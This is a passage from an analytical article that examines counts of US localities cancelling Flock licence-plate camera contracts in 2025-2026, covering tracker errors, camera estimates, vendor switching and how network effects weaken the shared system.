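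Frankfort, Kentucky, and Henry County, Missouri, are also on the list, but their contracts last into 2027 and it isn't clear whether their cameras are still recording. Manitowoc, Wisconsin, also has a contract that expires in 2027, but the mayor had all the cameras deactivated.

The list also has some plain errors. Newburgh, New York, and Newport, Kentucky, each appear twice, and removing the duplicates lowers the total to 282 places. The entries are also dated inconsistently. Richmond appears under October 2026, when its mayor made the announcement, while Cayuga Heights, New York, appears under September, when its contract expired, though its board had voted in June. Redmond, Washington, canceled in July but is missing from that month's entries.

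None of this changes the overall picture, because other counts are close to the institute's. For the first eight months of 2026, the institute counted 144 cancellations and Secure Justice counted 165, a difference that pauses could explain. The ACLU counted more than 55 localities in the year to mid-July, according to *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026), and the institute counted 55 in the twelve months through June. A third tracker, Ban Flock Cameras, counted 39 in the first five months of 2026, according to Common Dreams, and the institute counted 31. However, the trackers probably rely on many of the same local news stories and would miss the same quiet nonrenewals, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

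### When, how and by whom

The institute's entries bunch heavily in two months.

| Period | Cancellations |
|---|---|
| June to November 2025 | 11 |
| December 2025 | 10 |
| January to June 2026 | 36 |
| July 2026 | 22 |
| August 2026 | 86 |
| September 2026 | 89 |
| October 1 to 22, 2026 | 30 |

August and September 2026 account for more than three in five cases. In October the daily rate fell to less than half of September's. The drop may be partly due to a delay in adding new cases, and partly because the governments most willing to leave had already left.

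But the campaigns have continued. On December 5 Lamplight's *FlockWatch*, an automated tracker, reported that 47 places had ended or paused Flock cameras in the previous 30 days. That count is shaky, because the 47th place, Port St. Lucie, Florida, probably came from an old story. The headline the tracker logged gives a removal date of September 30. Still, the count is not far from October's rate, which works out to about 41 in 30 days. If October's rate held, the institute's list would reach roughly 340 by early December. San Diego, Columbus, League City and York all made their decisions after the October count.

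The institute classes 199 of its 284 entries as early terminations, 56 as nonrenewals, 14 as defunding and 15 as cancellations before deployment. Loose labeling inflates the number of early terminations, which includes Erlanger, Kentucky, where the council only voted not to renew. The institute also mislabels Newport as a cancellation before deployment, though the city's cameras were already up on a trial when it canceled.

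It is clear who made the decision in 220 entries, while most of the other 64 name only "the city" or "the county". Elected bodies such as councils and county boards made 132 of the 220 decisions, sheriffs 46, police chiefs or their departments 31 (about one in seven), and mayors 11. A single official or department therefore ended the program in about 40% of the clear cases, and in just over half of those it was a sheriff, who answers to voters.

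### From governments to cameras

A cancellation can remove two cameras, as in St. Paul, or 150, as in El Paso. Nobody has published a total. Camera counts are available for 17 of the places on the institute's list, and they average about 35 cameras each. Without El Paso and Knox County, Tennessee, where commissioners ordered the removal of 143 sheriff's cameras, the average is about 20. Multiplying these two averages by 282 places gives a rough estimate of 5,600 to 9,800 cameras, or 5% to 8% of Flock's 120,000.

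The upper figure is probably too high, because reporters are more likely to count the cameras in a big network than in a small one. But the estimate leaves out the 321 cameras Dallas gave up and San Diego's whole system. For comparison, The Record reported that metropolitan Atlanta alone has about 5,000 plate readers.

Flock's figure of 120,000 cameras dates from August, before most of the cancellations, and includes private cameras, which councils cannot cancel. The share of police cameras lost is therefore larger than the share of all cameras lost.

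The number of customers is just as vague. TechSpot reports more than 5,000 communities, while Young Americans for Liberty gives more than 6,000, citing a Washington Post report that used Flock's figures. An NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026) describes the 5,000 as law enforcement agencies. Counts of agencies and communities can differ because a city police department and a county sheriff may serve the same community.

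### Ten new cities for each one lost

Flock says it is still growing. Company spokesperson Courtney Terlecki said around the start of September that new city partnerships had outnumbered "nonrenewals" by about ten to one in 2026, according to TechSpot. The company did not say how many customers it had added.

It also matters what Flock counts as a nonrenewal. If it counts only contracts that ran out, it leaves out the early terminations that make up most of the institute's list. If it counts all 165 departures that Secure Justice counted in 2026, it must have signed about 1,650 new cities in eight months, a third of all the communities it claimed to serve. That seems unlikely, because Flock then announced layoffs on the grounds that growth had been too slow.

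Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, gave a lower ratio in August, when he forecast that the company would add seven customers in 2026 for every one that left, according to WNYC's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*. His figure may have included businesses and homeowners' associations as well as cities.

When Flock announced the layoffs in December, it called the past year "the most challenging we've faced" and named drones as its fastest-growing product line, ABC News reported. Growth was slower than expected, but the reported camera counts give no sign that the network is shrinking. Young Americans for Liberty cites a report that Flock passed 100,000 cameras in June, and the company claimed 120,000 in August. A gain of 20,000 cameras in two months seems too fast, so the June figure was probably out of date when it appeared.

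The campaigns have probably slowed Flock's national growth and shrunk its network in some regions. It is unknown whether the network as a whole has shrunk since August, because Flock has not published a new camera count.

### Why the list can't show which tactic worked

The most common tactic among the 284 cancellations is not necessarily the most effective, because the list leaves out places that kept their cameras. Suppose residents had filed records requests in 60 of 100 places that canceled and in 60 of 100 similar places that kept their cameras. There would then be no sign that the requests made any difference.

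The timing is a second reason for doubt. From January to June 2026 the list grew by six entries a month, and in August it grew by 86. Campaigners were already filing records requests and filling council chambers in the spring, so those tactics alone can't explain a 14-fold increase. More likely, national events made officials across the country more willing to listen. On August 2 the Washington Post published its count of officers who had misused the system. Protests followed in the middle of the month, and the Texas and Florida orders came at the end of it. Eleven entries cite one of those two orders.

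Governments also copied each other. The sheriff of Winnebago County, Wisconsin, and four nearby police departments announced in a joint statement that they were leaving after learning that their data had gone out of state. They count as five entries but in effect made one decision. Springfield, Oregon, canceled after revelations in neighboring Eugene. Tempe and Cave Creek, in Arizona, ended their contracts on the same day, according to Gioino. When one town follows another, a campaign in the second may get credit for a cancellation prompted by events in the first.

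To explain their decisions, officials in Salida, Colorado, cited a lack of results, and those in Killingworth, Connecticut, said the cameras weren't worth the cost. Those may be the real reasons, but a sheriff who doesn't want to be seen giving in to protesters can blame the budget, and one who already planned to cut the cameras can mention privacy to earn some goodwill.

Two entries suggest that theft and vandalism can help end a camera program. The sheriff of St. Louis County, Minnesota, decided not to renew after thieves took half the county's cameras, and the sheriff's department in King William County, Virginia, canceled after vandals damaged its cameras. Damage may make a small program too much trouble to run, even if it persuades nobody. Two entries are too few to show how often that happens, or how many officials instead became more determined to keep their cameras.

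### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers would have to list every government that had plate readers on some date before the wave, such as June 1, 2025, and follow all of them. They could build much of that list without Flock's help, because the sharing files that police departments release under open records laws name many of its customers.

For each government, they would record when residents filed a request, started a petition or uncovered a case of misuse, and whether officials then canceled, paused or renewed the program, tightened its rules, or bought more cameras. The order of events matters because campaigners often put the most work into places where they already expect to win. If a petition starts after three council members have turned against the cameras, it didn't cause their change of position.

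The places would also have to be alike in other respects, including size, politics, number of cameras and who controls the contract. Expiry dates could make the comparison easier, because whether a two-year contract ran out in September 2026 or March 2027 depends mostly on when the police signed it, which had nothing to do with the later campaigns. If towns with September dates canceled far more often than otherwise similar towns with March dates, that would be decent evidence that a renewal deadline helps opponents. Lamplight already logs approvals and renewals as well as cancellations, but its errors would need correcting by hand.

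### Cameras that stayed up or came back

Flock owns the cameras, and several cities have had trouble getting them removed. In Evanston, Illinois, the company put cameras back up after the city had terminated its contract. Despite the cease-and-desist letter, two cameras stayed up until late March 2026, about seven months after the contract ended, and came down after local journalists asked about them, according to Young Americans for Liberty, which draws on local reporting for this case and the next two.

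Cambridge, Massachusetts, had all 16 of its cameras taken down in October 2025. In late November, the company's technicians installed two more without telling the city, following a work order that should have been canceled. Cambridge called this a material breach and terminated the contract. Under an agreement like Bellevue's or Monroe's, a breach is one of the few ways to end the contract, so the mistake may have made it easier for Cambridge to leave.

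In Eugene, Oregon, a camera apparently never stopped running after the city ordered its 57 cameras shut off in October 2025, though some reports describe this case as a reinstallation too. A resident found on Flock's transparency portal that nearly 8,500 plates had been recorded in a 30-day period after the order, and the police chief confirmed that a camera had been running. That is fewer than 300 plates a day, which is consistent with one camera on a quiet street. In December, city staff unbolted 55 of the cameras instead of waiting for Flock's removal date.

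Three cases among 282 places are too few to show that this is common, and the Cambridge one looks like ordinary carelessness. But in most towns no resident checks the portal after the vote, so other cases could easily go unnoticed.

Removing cameras can also cost money. Monroe County, Indiana, agreed to spend $3,000 to take down six cameras when it canceled its contract more than a year early. That is $500 a camera, a small part of each one's annual rent.

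### Neighbors' and private cameras

A city's decision to end plate reader use applies only within its limits, and sometimes not to every camera there. Asheville still has other municipalities' cameras inside its boundaries. The city of Newburgh, New York, voted to end its contract, but the neighboring town of Newburgh, which has a separate government, still uses its own cameras. In Monroe County, Michigan, the county board ended plate reader use only in areas where it was paying.

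How much privacy a driver gains depends on the route. If someone passes two cameras in the city and two in the next town on the way to work, half of the records disappear when the city cancels its program. Police can still see that the car commutes every weekday and roughly when, but they can no longer tell where in the city it goes.

In Kosciusko County, Indiana, the county prosecutor ordered every agency in the county to stop using the cameras after the county council voted to stop funding them. Few campaigners have sought help from prosecutors, who usually have no say over a city's contracts. But police need prosecutors to bring their cases to court, so a prosecutor who objects to a kind of evidence has some influence over whether police collect it.

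Private cameras also remain when a city cancels its contract. If Norfolk canceled, the 43 Flock cameras in the city that belong to other owners would still be recording. They make up about a fifth of the local Flock cameras that Norfolk officers can search. Officers might lose direct access to them, but could request records from the owners or from a neighboring department that still had an account. Neither tracker counts homeowners' associations or shopping centers, so it is unclear whether private customers are leaving too.

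### Another company's cameras

The Colorado cities of Denver and Longmont signed contracts with Flock's competitors in 2026. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told investors that "a significant number of agencies" wanted to switch to its readers, but the company declined to tell NPR how much business it had gained. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation called such a switch "just replacing one color of camera for another."

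Guariglia is mostly right, since the new cameras will record the same drivers. But switching providers takes a city's records out of Flock's national pool, and sharing through that pool was the main complaint in many places. Fitchburg, Wisconsin, left for this reason. Its council decided not to renew for 2027 and gave the police 120 days to find a provider that offers more control over access. "Our city is not against the technology," Mayor Julia Arata-Fratta told Lee. The benefit could fade if Axon's customers start sharing as widely as Flock's do. Langley wondered why Denver had chosen a company that works with Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

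Other governments declined to replace Flock with another vendor. In September 2026 the council in Englewood, Colorado, voted unanimously to cancel its Flock contract and rejected a proposal to install Axon cameras instead. Albany, California, voted against Motorola's readers on September 8, three days before its Flock contract expired. Pulaski County, Missouri, dropped Flock and declined an Axon contract, and the council in Princeton, Texas, voted 5 to 1 to stop using both Flock and Motorola.

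In March 2026, Tempe's council approved a free 60-day trial of three fixed Axon cameras, which local media described as a test of an alternative to Flock. Five months later the city shut off its 33 Flock cameras, and Councilman Bobby Nichols said it needed to "stop looking for other ALPR providers" (Centers, 2026, *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*). Mayor Corey Woods attributed the decision to the potential for abuse, which applied to Axon's cameras as much as to Flock's.

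The institute leaves cities that switch suppliers, such as Denver, off its list, but it can't know which cities will cancel now and sign with another supplier next year. Oshkosh is on the list, although its police began looking for another supplier soon after the vote. Some of the 282 places will probably have plate readers again by 2028.

### Places that kept or added cameras

Most governments with plate readers have kept them, many without ever voting on it. A contract that renews automatically needs no decision. A complete list of the places that kept their cameras would therefore be mostly towns where nobody raised the subject.

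Murfreesboro, Tennessee, signed a contract for 15 readers in August 2025 and expanded it weeks later. Its police now operate 106. On June 18, 2026, staff presented the program to the city council as an information item, and the minutes record no action. At the same meeting, the council voted 7 to 0 for a two-year, $243,898 contract for Flock's gunshot detectors. Young Americans for Liberty, which collected the documents, found that 138 organizations had access to the city's plate records.

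Elsewhere, officials chose to keep their cameras after a dispute. Conroe, Texas, kept funding 51 cameras in September while 23 other governments in the state were pulling back, according to KLIF's *Texas Flock Revolt* (2026). Ellensburg, Washington, renewed its contract in the fall, according to DeFlock The USA's *Why Flock Pulling Cameras From One County Raises Flags* (2026).

Dunwoody, Georgia, has the most specific case for keeping the cameras. It has 51,000 residents but three million square feet of shops, so a large share of the people who steal there may live elsewhere. A camera that identifies a stranger's car is more useful there than in a village where the police know most of the drivers. Mayor Lynn Deutsch advises other cities to start by having police and civilian leaders assess together what the city needs. A city that did this before buying could also judge the cameras against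 that assessment when the contract came up for renewal.

### Whether the cameras lose value as others leave

Richmond's mayor said the system was "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. Police pay for their own city's cameras partly to get access to everyone else's. Brian Hofer, the executive director of Secure Justice, expects cancellations to weaken the shared network because each one leaves the remaining agencies with fewer places to search.

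Arithmetic partly supports Hofer. If every agency can search every other agency's cameras and 5% of the agencies leave, the number of possible pairings falls by about 10%. But most of those pairings hardly matter, because a detective in Richmond needs cameras a few miles outside the city far more often than cameras in Oregon.

The loss therefore affected Richmond more than a national average would suggest. Henrico County, which borders the city, voted in October to end its contract months early, and at least 18 other Virginia governments are on the institute's list. Virginia's ban on sharing plate data with other states probably made these neighbors even more important, because agencies that can't share their records with other states have less to offer in exchange for access to data there.

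If the cameras' usefulness to a town depends on whether neighboring towns have them too, campaigners may gain more from winning in five adjoining towns than in five scattered across a state. The joint departure in Wisconsin had that effect, whether or not anyone planned it.

So far, however, there is little evidence of a chain reaction. Cancellations slowed in October, when the network had just lost more customers than ever before. A mayor can also say the cameras have become less useful to avoid siding with either the police or the protesters. And officials can see a gap in the network as a reason to fill it. In Virginia's Shenandoah Valley, Rockingham County was installing Flock cameras in 2026 while Harrisonburg and Elkton, both surrounded by the county, were taking theirs down.
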